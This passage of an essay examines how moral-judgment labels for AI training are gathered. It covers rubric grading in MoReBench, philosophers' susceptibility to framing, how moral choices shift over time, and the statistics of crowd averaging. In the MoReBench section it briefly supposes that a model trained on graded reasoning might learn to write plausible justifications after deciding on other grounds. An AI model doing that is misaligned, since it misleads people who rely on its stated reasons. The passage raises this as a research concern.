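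The team recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had doctorates. For each scenario, one of them wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and another reviewed the list. The 23,018 criteria together cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, how it weighs them, how clearly it proceeds, and whether the resulting advice is useful and harmless. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

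Suppose the list for the unappealing meal had only three entries: +3 for considering the friend's feelings, +2 for suggesting a way to thank her without eating everything, and −3 for recommending something dangerous. Reasoning that considered her feelings and recommended nothing dangerous, but didn't suggest a way to thank her, would earn six of the eight available points, or 75%. The criteria don't specify whether he should eat the meal.

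To test whether the criteria favoured one conclusion, experts wrote good arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the scenarios. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small preference, but this is better evidence of neutrality than most moral datasets have.

Philosophers supply the 23,018 criteria, but grading every model against them by hand would be far too slow, so another language model does it and can make mistakes. When two experts independently checked whether answers met the criteria, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team compared possible grading models with the experts' marks and chose one that scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much.

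The models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, met about four-fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations against one another. (The averages are 77.5% and 41.5% in the text, but 81.1% and 47.9% in the table of results.) These scores were almost unrelated to the models' scores in mathematics, coding or general reasoning. Newer models may well do better, but developers shouldn't assume that moral reasoning improves automatically with other abilities.

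In several model families, the smallest model scored highest, apparently because writing out more steps gave it more chances to meet a criterion. When the team adjusted for length, the largest model scored highest in most families. Training on the unadjusted score would partly reward wordiness, a weakness that answer ratings have too.

*MoReBench* mainly grades the reasoning that models produce before their final reply, though for commercial models it usually grades a summary of that reasoning. After adjusting for length, models with better reasoning tended to give somewhat better replies, but with so few models the correlation of 0.47 could be due to chance. Without the adjustment, it was only 0.21. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a model reached its answer because of the reasons it wrote down. A person can decide to skip a friend's dinner and then come up with an excellent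 justification, and a model trained on graded reasoning might learn to do the same.

Chen and colleagues went further and trained models on reasons. They taught three small language models to rewrite toxic replies. Some versions learned only from toxic replies paired with corrected versions, while others also learned from explanations of which words were the problem. On an automatic scale from 0 to 1, the rewritten replies had an average toxicity of between 0.42 and 0.49 without the explanations and below 0.04 with them. The comparison may overstate the benefit of explanations, though. The models trained without them did worse than the same models did when simply asked to rewrite the reply, without this training, which suggests that something was wrong with the training.

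The explanations came from a commercial chatbot. For the more complicated moral cases, the researchers gave it the dataset's verdict and asked it to explain why that verdict was right. If the annotator was mistaken, the chatbot would write a plausible defence of the mistake. Such explanations may stop a model from relying on offensive words alone, but they can't correct the verdicts they start from. To get reasons that could correct them, a developer would have to ask the people who judged the cases to explain their verdicts, and be willing to discard any that nobody can defend.

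### Philosophers have biases too

A simpler proposal keeps the labels but changes who provides them. Ethicists could label moral cases, just as doctors label medical scans. Five philosophers would judge the airport promise instead of five online workers, and the developer would store their majority verdict.

Moral experts are hard to identify. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, point out that a tennis player wins or loses matches, whereas moral expertise has no such measure and no agreed standard for identifying who has it. A doctorate in ethics is easy to check, but it shows that someone can argue well about moral questions, which may not be the same as getting them right. Experts are also demographically unrepresentative. Of the people who wrote criteria for MoReBench, 74% were men and 55% lived in the United States.

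Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich argued in 2013 that anyone who defends philosophers' intuitions on grounds of expertise must show that those intuitions differ from ordinary people's and that irrelevant factors are less likely to affect them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested the second claim in an experiment. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they reported that changing the order of moral dilemmas shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

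A follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave expertise a better chance to make a difference. It tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One problem described a disease that would kill 800 people. Participants could save 200 for certain or take a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise save nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others how many would "die", although the options were the same.

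| Share choosing the gamble | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

These figures also include a similar problem about a nuclear accident. The wording shifted philosophers' answers by 47 percentage points and other academics' by 40, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance. If five philosophers chose a label by majority vote, they would probably favour the gamble after reading one version and the safe option after reading the other.

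Some psychologists think the wording might matter for a good reason: "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200", which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whenever people read it. But answers moved closer to an even split when participants had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. Experts who knew about such experiments should also have realised the numbers were meant to be exact.

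Order also affected judgments about the trolley problem. Across all participants, 24% rated pushing a man and flipping a switch as equally good or bad when they saw the switch first, compared with 45% when they saw the push first. Among specialists in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings to the switch and the other case, which was either a push or a drop through a trapdoor, when the switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. With only 99 specialists, this comparison doesn't show that they are more easily swayed, but it also provides no evidence that they are less easily swayed.

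Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the others. Order and wording affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who said they had held a stable view of the problem for some time were also no less affected.

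Philosophers normally give a case more thought than a minute and a half with a questionnaire allows. They may spend months on it, compare it with other cases and let colleagues attack their conclusions. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends ethicists' use of thought experiments against these studies, arguing that expertise depends on how one considers the scenario. This is a fair defence of moral philosophy, but it gives less support to expert labels, because a project that needs 100,000 labels can't have experts consider each case so thoroughly.

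According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings. Expertise may still help a little. In a broader test of five biases, ethicists fell for some but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that imagining themselves rather than somebody else acting shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction. Replacing crowd workers with philosophers could therefore change the errors in a dataset without reducing them.

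None of these experiments tested judgments about broken promises or blunt remarks, so we don't know whether philosophers would label everyday cases better than online workers. The experiments also don't show that specialist knowledge is useless. A medical ethicist may know what a ventilator does and what the law requires, and can point out considerations a layperson would miss. This supports asking experts for reasons, as the MoReBench team did, more than it supports storing their verdicts.

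### Why principles and verdicts need each other

In Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, a person moves back and forth between principles and judgments about cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she has less reason to believe, and she repeats the process if a new case creates another conflict.

One principle is that you must keep a promise unless keeping it would cause serious harm. By this principle, the brother was wrong to stay in bed because he was tired, but not if he had been awake for 30 hours and would have been dangerous at the wheel. If he had promised to help his sister steal a small sum from a large company, which would hardly cause serious harm, the principle implies that he must do it. Nearly everyone would reject that conclusion, so the principle needs another exception, for promises to do something wrong. In other cases it is people's verdict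 that should change, such as when they judge the brother differently depending on his sister's name.

On this view, moral judgment needs both verdicts and principles. It took verdicts to show that the rule about promises needed an exception, but people also need principles to have grounds for rejecting a verdict that most people share. Anthropic's 2026 constitution similarly tells Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. Delphi-Hybrid combined rules and verdicts only mechanically, since nobody reconsidered either.

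Reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee the right answer, since two people who start with different convictions can end up with different sets of coherent principles. The order in which people meet cases may matter too. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the trolley cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. The follow-up didn't reproduce this difference (59% and 62%), but it did find that philosophers' views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face depended on whether they had just read about a push or a trapdoor. Anyone who adjusts principles to fit cases should therefore vary the cases and their order, and check whether they reach the same principles.

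Under this approach, a developer would use crowd verdicts as evidence for testing principles, and go back to the workers when the two conflict. This costs more than taking a majority vote, and it only works if workers can explain themselves and change their minds. The worker who thought of the taxi could mention it, and the other four would have to decide whether it matters.

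## How moral answers change with wording, order and time

A worker who clicks "wrong" for the airport promise is answering one version of the sentence on one day, but the developer who stores her answer wants to know what she thinks about promises like this one. If she would have clicked "not wrong" after reading a different case first, or a week later, her click is a weak measure of her view. Psychologists have tested the effects of wording and order on tens of thousands of people, and recent studies have asked people to make the same moral choice on different days.

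### "Saved" and "die"

A *framing effect* occurs when rewording a case changes people's judgments without changing anything important in the case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a version of the best-known example, the disease problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original, 72% of participants favoured a programme when told it would certainly save 200 of 600 people, but only 22% favoured it when told that 400 would die.

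McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. When different people read the two wordings, *d* was 0.50. If people's leanings follow a bell curve and a case splits them evenly overall, this means that about 60% choose an option under one wording and 40% under the other. When the same people read both wordings, *d* was 0.67. That doesn't show a larger effect, because in such experiments researchers divide by the spread of people's changes between wordings instead of the spread of their answers.

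The true effect is probably smaller. Small studies with weak effects were rarer than expected, and many results were only just statistically significant, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished. A standard correction, which adds 93 hypothetical missing results, lowers *d* to 0.22, or about 54% against 46%. That figure depends on guesses about the missing results, but it is still clearly above zero. The philosopher Knobe (2025) likewise finds in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that framing research still looks solid, whereas many famous priming results failed to replicate.

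The size of the effect depended little on who took part. It was practically the same online and in person, so there is no reason to think that online workers are immune to it. But about 85% of the results came from the disease problem or close variations on it. The effect was 0.54 or 0.55 for the original problem, depending on the comparison, and 0.53 for the variations. It was only 0.46 for everything except the original, including the variations, so the few cases that were very different presumably showed a weaker effect. Also, people answering the disease problem say which programme they favour, which isn't quite the same as saying what is morally right. The pooled figure is therefore weak evidence of how much a change of wording would affect a label such as "rude".

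### How many people reverse their verdict?

Averages can hide how individual answers change. Suppose 100 workers rate how wrong an action is from 0 to 100, and a new wording lowers the average from 70 to 60. Everyone's rating may have fallen by ten points without anyone switching from "wrong" to "not wrong", or ten workers may have gone from 100 to 0 while the other 90 didn't move. A dataset that stores only "wrong" or "not wrong" would stay the same in the first case and lose ten "wrong" labels in the second. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that a change in the strength of people's intuitions is a problem even if their verdicts stay the same. Such a change would also be a problem for developers who train on ratings.

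In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) estimated how many moral verdicts would change if the wording or order of the cases changed. One of her examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Participants rated the lie once with Nick and Kathy as strangers and once with them as friends. Of those who read about strangers first, 88% rated the lie as worse between friends, compared with 66% of those who read about friends first. Demaree-Cotton took this difference to mean that 22% of people would have given a different verdict in the other order and 78% would have given the same one. She did the same for about 30 statistically significant effects, most of them order effects, and found that on average 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same.

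McDonald and colleagues correctly object that the difference between two groups is not the share of people who would change their verdict. Subtraction can underestimate that share but not overestimate it, because people who change in opposite directions cancel out in the group figures. If a share *p* gives a particular verdict in one order and a share *q* gives it in the other, the share who would reverse lies between |*p* − *q*| and the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. Four results that Demaree-Cotton lists show how wide that range can be.

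| Verdict | One order | Other order | Share who would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lie is worse between friends than between strangers | 88% | 66% | 22% to 46% |
| A harmful act is worse than an omission | 80% | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| Flipping the trolley switch is acceptable | 94% | 78% | 16% to 28% |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge is acceptable | 46% | 48% | 2% to 94% |

Demaree-Cotton counts the footbridge verdict as unaffected by order because the two groups, which saw the cases in different orders, gave almost the same answers. The same figures are compatible with 94% of people giving a different answer had they seen the other order, about half in each direction. That is implausible, but an experiment that compares separate groups can't rule it out.

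Researchers can test whether wording changes a person's answer by showing the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. But some people would change their answer even if the wording stayed the same, and those changes would look like an effect of wording. A researcher who shows the "saved" version on Monday and the "die" version on Thursday therefore needs a second group who read the same version on both days.

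### How much error is too much?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a Duke University philosopher and co-author of the meta-analysis, has long argued that framing effects undermine moral intuitions. If a person approves of an action under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, at least one of her answers is wrong, even if we can't tell which. When this happens often enough, he argues, nobody should trust a moral intuition without independent support.

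Demaree-Cotton accepts most of this argument but denies that it happens often enough. Sinnott-Armstrong once suggested that a belief isn't justified if it has a 45% chance of being wrong, and she thinks a process that leaves 80% of verdicts unchanged is a long way from that. Her figure for unchanged verdicts is probably too high, as the table shows. But a person who reverses her verdict is wrong under only one of the two descriptions. If 20% of people reverse and each description is equally common, framing guarantees an error in only 10% of answers. (People who never change their answer can of course be wrong every time.)

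She also expects everyday judgments to be steadier than those in the experiments, which mostly use strange dilemmas. Outside ethics, framing has less effect on people who feel strongly about an issue or are personally involved. If she is right, labels about promises and rudeness would be more reliable than the experiments suggest, but she says this needs testing.

Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors reply that the acceptable amount of error depends on what is at stake, and that wording outcomes as gains or losses is only one of many influences on moral judgment. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argued that framing effects would be a problem even if they were as small as their opponents estimate. Several influences may also act at once. If three independent influences each left 80% of verdicts unchanged, only 51% would remain unchanged by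 all three. Demaree-Cotton points out that nobody had studied such combinations, so the influences may well overlap and change fewer verdicts than this.

Most of this dispute is about whether a person may trust her intuition without further argument, which a developer doesn't have to do. She can accept Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion, keep the labels, and look for the independent support he asks for. She should look harder if the model will advise doctors than if it will filter rude comments.

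### The same choice on different days

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of changes over time. Participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their dependants, their drinking and their criminal record. Each session contained 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order each time to make them harder to recognise. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

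For each repeated choice, the researchers calculated a person's *response stability*:

response stability = times she chose her more frequent answer ÷ times she saw the choice.

The paper describes response stability in words as the share of answers that "deviate from the dominant response", which is the opposite of its formula, but the results follow the formula. If a woman sees the same two patients ten times and chooses patient A eight times, her response stability is 0.8, and the other 20% of her answers are unstable. On average, between 6% and 20% of answers were unstable, depending on the choice.

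These percentages may make people's answers sound more consistent than they are. Two of the woman's ten answers, picked at random, will differ 36% of the time. The measure also overstates the stability of people with no view, because it takes whichever answer they gave more often as the standard. Someone who flipped a coin every time would have an average stability of about 0.66 over the six viewings in three sessions.

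Answers were much steadier when the choice was easy. In two of the repeated choices, seven of the eight details favoured one patient, and people rarely changed their answer. They changed it more often when the advantages were evenly divided. The researchers also used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each detail. People changed their answers more often when those weights made the two patients nearly equal.

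*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of this study, had fewer participants but up to ten sessions. In the larger of its two experiments, with 52 people, only five never changed an answer to a repeated choice. Stability was over 99% for choices on which nearly everyone agreed and 86–88% for controversial ones, which supports the idea that each person's answers are more stable where people agree with each other. The labels in a dataset like ETHICS are probably fairly stable because it keeps only cases that most workers agree on, but this leaves out the close calls.

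Like answer ratings, the kidney choices compare two options. If two contractors had identical views but each chose against those views in 16% of comparisons, they would agree with each other only 73% of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time when they ranked chatbot replies. Some of the apparent disagreement between raters could therefore be inconsistency within each rater, although the similar figures don't show that the contractors had identical views, and ranking replies is a different task from choosing patients. A company could check by giving raters some of the same pairs again.

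### Do people's priorities change too?

A person can give different answers to a close call without changing what she cares about. To see whether priorities changed as well, Keswani and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on each person's 60 choices from a single session. They then had the models from two sessions predict her choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. *Model stability* measures how far the two sets of predictions agree beyond chance:

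model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the models from two sessions agree on 85% of the pairs, and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, model stability is 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). People whose answers varied more also tended to have models that varied more (a correlation of 0.65), as expected, since the models learn from the answers. A few stray answers among 60 can change the weights a model learns, even if the person's real priorities stay the same.

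The 2024 study by Boerstler and colleagues gives some idea of how much disagreement comes from the method itself. They simulated a perfectly consistent chooser and put its choices through the same procedure. With one kind of model, predictions from different sessions agreed 89% of the time for the simulated chooser, 83% for the real participants in the larger experiment, and 78% for pairs of different participants. So more than half of the disagreement between a real participant's sessions would have appeared even if the participant had been perfectly consistent. The rest could come from changed priorities or careless answers. It is still a little concerning that predictions from the same person's sessions agreed only five percentage points more often than predictions from different people's sessions.

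People who give unstable moral answers are harder for AI to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared participants whose answers and models were both relatively stable with participants for whom both were relatively unstable. Two kinds of neural network, trained separately for each person, made more errors on the unstable group. For one kind, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher. GPT-2, an old language model they trained on everyone's choices together, had an error rate 5 points higher on the unstable group, but it was less accurate than the individual networks for both groups.

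Some of this extra error would occur even if the models had learned people's views correctly. If a woman has a settled view but departs from it in one answer out of five, a model that has learned her view perfectly will still disagree with 20% of her recorded answers. But errors on the unstable group also tended to grow with the number of choices since training, which would be odd if those people had settled views and their answers varied only by chance.

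### What a recorded choice leaves out

In twenty interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), members of the American public chose between kidney patients and explained their reasoning aloud.

People choosing between patients often used more complicated methods than adding up each patient's advantages. Half used cut-offs or similar rules. One saw no reason to distinguish between one dependent child and two, because either way a child could lose a parent, and ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. Two others counted child dependants only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough to suggest that they were. When the choice was hard, some awarded points to each patient, while others decided on a single detail. A model that gives every detail a fixed weight can't represent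 most of these rules, so it may wrongly classify a person who uses one as inconsistent.

We also can't tell from a recorded choice how confident the person was. Six of the 20 participants expressed uncertainty, and some said that more information about the patients could change their decision. One participant who chose a patient with a dependent child added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." In the data, that choice would look the same as one made without hesitation. People's answers can also change without any change in their values if they fill in missing facts differently, such as by imagining a toddler on Monday and a teenager on Thursday.

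During the interview, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about which details mattered. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, but later used it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. That person seems to have found a reason for the change, which makes it hard to dismiss as noise. But 20 interviews are too few to estimate how common such discoveries are, and people may make up reasons because an interviewer is waiting for one.

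### Noise or better judgment?

Suppose Tom and Maria each see the same pair of patients ten times and choose patient A seven times and patient B three times, so both have a response stability of 0.7. Tom's choices of B are scattered among his choices of A, while Maria chooses A seven times in a row and then B three times. Tom is probably wavering, and his most frequent answer is the best guess at his view. Maria may have changed her mind, in which case her most frequent answer no longer reflects her view.

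Knowing the order of Maria's answers helps, but it isn't enough to tell whether her judgment improved. In the kidney study, participants with the steadiest answers came to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, either of which can lead to exactly the same choices. These people may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers the better training targets. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, in which case a developer should prefer the earlier answers.

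When people's moral answers change over time, AI could follow the earlier preference, the later one, some mixture or neither. Developers have technical methods for several of these options, such as giving recent answers more weight or reducing the influence of answers that look like mistakes. Each method assumes a cause for the change. For example, a developer might give the latest answers more weight because she assumes people are learning, but those answers may have changed because people were bored, and the model would then be trained on choices made out of boredom.

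A better test is whether the person endorses the change. A researcher could show Maria both of her answers and ask which one she stands by, and why. If she says she hadn't noticed how little the transplant would help patient A, her later answer is closer to her considered view. If she can't say why she switched, the developer should treat the case as unsettled for her. Maria could still endorse a bad reason, so this test can help identify her view but not who should get the kidney.

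### Asking again, rewording and waiting

Repeating a question removes some of the chance variation in one person's answers. If a worker gives her usual verdict 80% of the time, and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 90% of the time and the majority of five about 94% of the time. If she is evenly torn, repetition will reveal that but won't make her verdict more stable. Repetition is also expensive, and participants drop out. Of the 1,227 participants in the kidney study who passed its attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions, and those who stay may be unusually conscientious. It would be cheaper to repeat only a small sample of cases to find the kinds on which people waver.

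A worker who always gives the same answer may be repeating the same mistake. If "400 will die" pushes her towards the gamble every time she reads it, asking her five times will make her answer look very reliable. Finding this error requires *paired wordings*, two descriptions that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. Giving each version to different workers is enough to detect an average effect. To measure how many workers change their answers, researchers can give both versions to the same people a few days apart, with some exact repeats to show how many would change even if the wording stayed the same. Researchers can later use the same pairs to test a trained model, since models have their own sensitivity to wording.

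Someone must first decide which differences in wording shouldn't matter. In one experiment, 65% of people thought it permissible for "you" to divert the trolley, and 90% thought it permissible for "John". Sinnott-Armstrong regards this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton thinks people may reasonably judge the two differently, because they know more about their own motives and abilities than about John's. Developers of moral datasets face the same question when they choose whether the brother in the airport case should be "I", "you" or "he". When two wordings produce different verdicts, averaging the verdicts also averages the effects of the wordings, so the result could be further from the worker's considered view than one of her original answers.

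Giving people extra time helps less than one might expect. In the 2024 study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average, against 9 or 10), probably because they hesitate over close calls. The delay therefore doesn't show that thinking makes answers worse, but it is another reason not to sort labels by response time. Asking philosophers and other academics to pause and reflect didn't protect them from the effects of order and wording. The kidney interviews suggest using the extra time to ask workers for their reasons and let them revise their answers, while recording both versions.

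Studies that lasted a week or two can't establish whether people would give the same answers a year later. The participants were also laypeople making hypothetical decisions about strangers. Transplant surgeons might answer more consistently, and so might people judging everyday family matters, such as whether a brother should have got out of bed.

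## What averaging over many people corrects and what it leaves

Asking one worker the same question five times mostly shows how much that worker's answers vary. Averaging the answers of five different workers also evens out some of the differences between them, which is why developers usually pay several people to judge each case. Averaging helps more when some workers err in one direction and others in the opposite one.

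### What an average converges to

Suppose workers rate the brother who broke his airport promise on a scale from 1 (did nothing wrong) to 7 (did something very wrong). A simple model of worker *i*'s rating is

*xᵢ* = *θ* + *b* + *eᵢ*.

Here *θ* is the considered answer, *b* is the shared bias and *eᵢ* is the worker's random error. The random errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*.

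The mean rating of *n* workers misses the considered answer by *b* + *ē*, where *ē* is the mean of their random errors. Squaring this gives *b*² + 2*bē* + *ē*². The middle term averages zero because *ē* does. The last term averages *σ*²/*n*, since the mean of *n* independent errors has one *n*th of the variance of a single error. The expected squared error is therefore

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Suppose workers are half a point too harsh on average (*b* = 0.5), perhaps because they all picture the sister crying at the kerb, and their random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (*σ* = 1.5). One rater then has an expected squared error of 2.50. Averaging five raters reduces it to 0.70 and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 0.27, but no number of raters can bring it below 0.25. At nine raters, shared bias and random error contribute equally. Beyond that, a developer would gain more from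 finding out why people are too harsh than from hiring more raters.

A researcher can't detect a shared bias from the ratings alone. The mean could be 5.5 because the considered answer is 5 and everyone is half a point too harsh, or because the considered answer is 5.5 and nobody is too harsh. A narrow margin of error on a crowd's average shows only that another crowd of the same kind would probably give a similar average.

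Shared bias does less damage in comparisons if it affects both options equally. A contractor who marks every reply half a point too low will still rank them correctly, and a reward model learns only from the differences between scores. But if contractors overrate long replies, the bias raises the longer reply's score more, and hiring more contractors won't fix the ranking.

The formula also assumes that all the workers would reach the same considered answer. If they wouldn't, *θ* becomes the average of their considered answers, and real differences of opinion count as random error. Suppose that 1.44 of the variance of 2.25 comes from such differences and 0.81 from the same worker answering differently at different times. The mean has a variance of 0.37 if five workers answer twice each and 0.23 if ten workers answer once, so asking new people gives a more precise estimate of the average than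 asking the same people again.

### Errors that move together

Workers' errors may also be correlated. If a story about a stranded sister goes viral in the week of the survey, most workers that week may be harsher than usual. The same can happen if they see one another's votes. When any two workers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the mean is no longer *σ*²/*n* but

*σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

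As *n* grows, this approaches *ρσ*² instead of zero. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a big difference to the expected squared error:

| Raters | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.48 |

A hundred raters with this correlation reduce random error only as much as nine independent raters would. But an error caused by one week's news will be different next month. A developer can reduce it by collecting judgments over several months and recruiting raters from several places. She can detect it if the monthly averages differ by more than random error would explain. This comparison won't detect a bias that people have in every month and every place.

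### When more votes make the answer worse

Many datasets store a majority verdict instead of an average. The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, shows when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. It assumes two options, one of which is right, and an odd number of people who vote independently and each have the same probability *p* of being right. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance approaches zero.

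With five voters, the probability of a right majority is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵,

which adds up the chances of exactly three, four and five right votes. If *p* is 0.7, the majority is right 84% of the time, and if *p* is 0.4, only 32% of the time. With 101 voters, the figures are over 99.9% and about 2%. Anyone who doubts that moral questions have true answers can take "right" to mean the verdict that the voters would endorse after reflection.

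The same five workers can each be more likely right than wrong in one case and more likely wrong than right in another. They have had plenty of feedback about broken promises, so each might have a 70% chance of judging such a case correctly. They have had no feedback about deleting a digital mind, and a misleading intuition that most of them share could lower that chance to 40%. These probabilities are invented, since nobody can measure *p* without knowing the right answers. But the example shows why a crowd's success on familiar cases is no evidence that it will do well on unfamiliar ones, where adding workers could make the label less accurate.

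We can't tell from a crowd's level of agreement whether its members are more likely to be right than wrong. A crowd in which everyone has a 70% chance of being right splits in the same pattern as one in which everyone has a 30% chance, and both will usually look fairly united.

Keeping only the cases with strong agreement, as ETHICS did, makes labels more accurate if workers are usually right, but less accurate if they are usually wrong. Suppose a developer keeps a case only if at least four of five workers agree. When each worker is right 70% of the time, she keeps 56% of the cases, and their labels are right 94% of the time, compared with 84% for a majority vote on all the cases. When each worker is right 40% of the time, she keeps 42% of the cases, and accuracy falls from 32% to 21%.

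### Who is in the crowd

A crowd's average also depends on who is in it. Suppose a population is split equally between two groups, a harsher one that rates the airport promise 5 on average and another that rates it 3, so the population's average is 4. If 90% of the workers come from the harsher group, the crowd's average approaches 4.8 as more workers are added in that proportion. That average has a shared bias of 0.8 as an estimate of the population's view, even if no worker has made a mistake.

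A developer who knows which group each worker belongs to can correct this by giving both groups equal weight. The reweighting increases random error, because half of the result then depends on a tenth of the workers. With 100 workers, the corrected average is only about as precise as one from 36 workers drawn equally from both groups. The correction also requires a record of who the workers were, which the public version of Social Chemistry doesn't include.

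The makeup of the crowd matters more for some moral questions than for others. Workers in India and the United States gave nearly the same verdicts on the simple ETHICS scenarios, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine from different parts of the world differed considerably in how strongly they favoured the young. A developer could use a narrow crowd for questions like those in ETHICS, but would need a broader one for dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine.

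In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined which groups' opinions reward models trained on answer ratings match most closely. Elle tested seven publicly available models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys, covering 60 demographic groups. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100%, and compared these with the percentages of each group that had chosen each answer.

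Suppose a question has three ordered answers, from "agree" to "disagree", and a group chose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If the reward model's scores translate into 30%, 30% and 40%, we would have to move the group's answers by an average of 0.4 steps to match the model's. The largest possible move is two steps, so the match is 1 − 0.4/2, or 0.8.

How well a reward model matched respondents overall depended mainly on the model. In a second dataset, which came from people who had talked with chatbots, the best model's match with all respondents together was 0.930 and the worst model's was 0.732. The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was more consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

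Elle tried to make the models match particular groups by putting a description such as "I was born as a female" before the question. In most cases, the models matched the group better without the description.

The experiment doesn't show that Southern contractors without degrees rated the replies. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so some of the pattern may come from the text it first learned from. The measure may also be responsible. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, its percentages will be nearly even, and it will best match whichever groups disagree most among themselves, whatever they believe. This would fit another of Elle's findings, that groups with more extreme political views tended to match less well. The questions were also about general opinions, not verdicts on particular actions, and most of the data dates from 2024. Still, the consistent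 order suggests that averaging the scores of several reward models would not remove the favouritism, because the models favour similar groups.

### What a majority label throws away

If 98 of 100 workers call one action wrong and 60 of 100 call another wrong, a dataset of majority labels records both as "wrong". Training on those labels pushes the model's probability of "wrong" towards 100% in both cases, so the model learns to be confident about the second action even though 40 of the 100 workers didn't call it wrong.

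Discarding divisive cases avoids false labels of this kind, but it also removes the examples a model could use to learn that a question is contested. Users will still ask about mercy killing, and a model trained only on near-unanimous verdicts may answer as confidently as it does about broken promises.

A developer can instead train on the *distribution of answers*, meaning the share of people who gave each one. If 60% said "wrong", the loss for a predicted probability *p* becomes

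−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*).

The loss is lowest when *p* is 0.6, at about 0.67. A prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 1.85, although its loss would be close to zero under the majority label. Keeping every worker's answer as a separate training example has the same effect, because the average of the losses is given by the same formula.

The shares have to come from enough people, though. If 60% of a population would say "wrong", exactly three members of a panel of five will say so only 35% of the time, and 32% of the time a majority of the panel will say "not wrong". Five workers per case may be enough for a rough majority verdict on an easy question, but they give a poor estimate of how divided people are. The shares also don't show whether the workers disagree with each other or each waver between the two answers.

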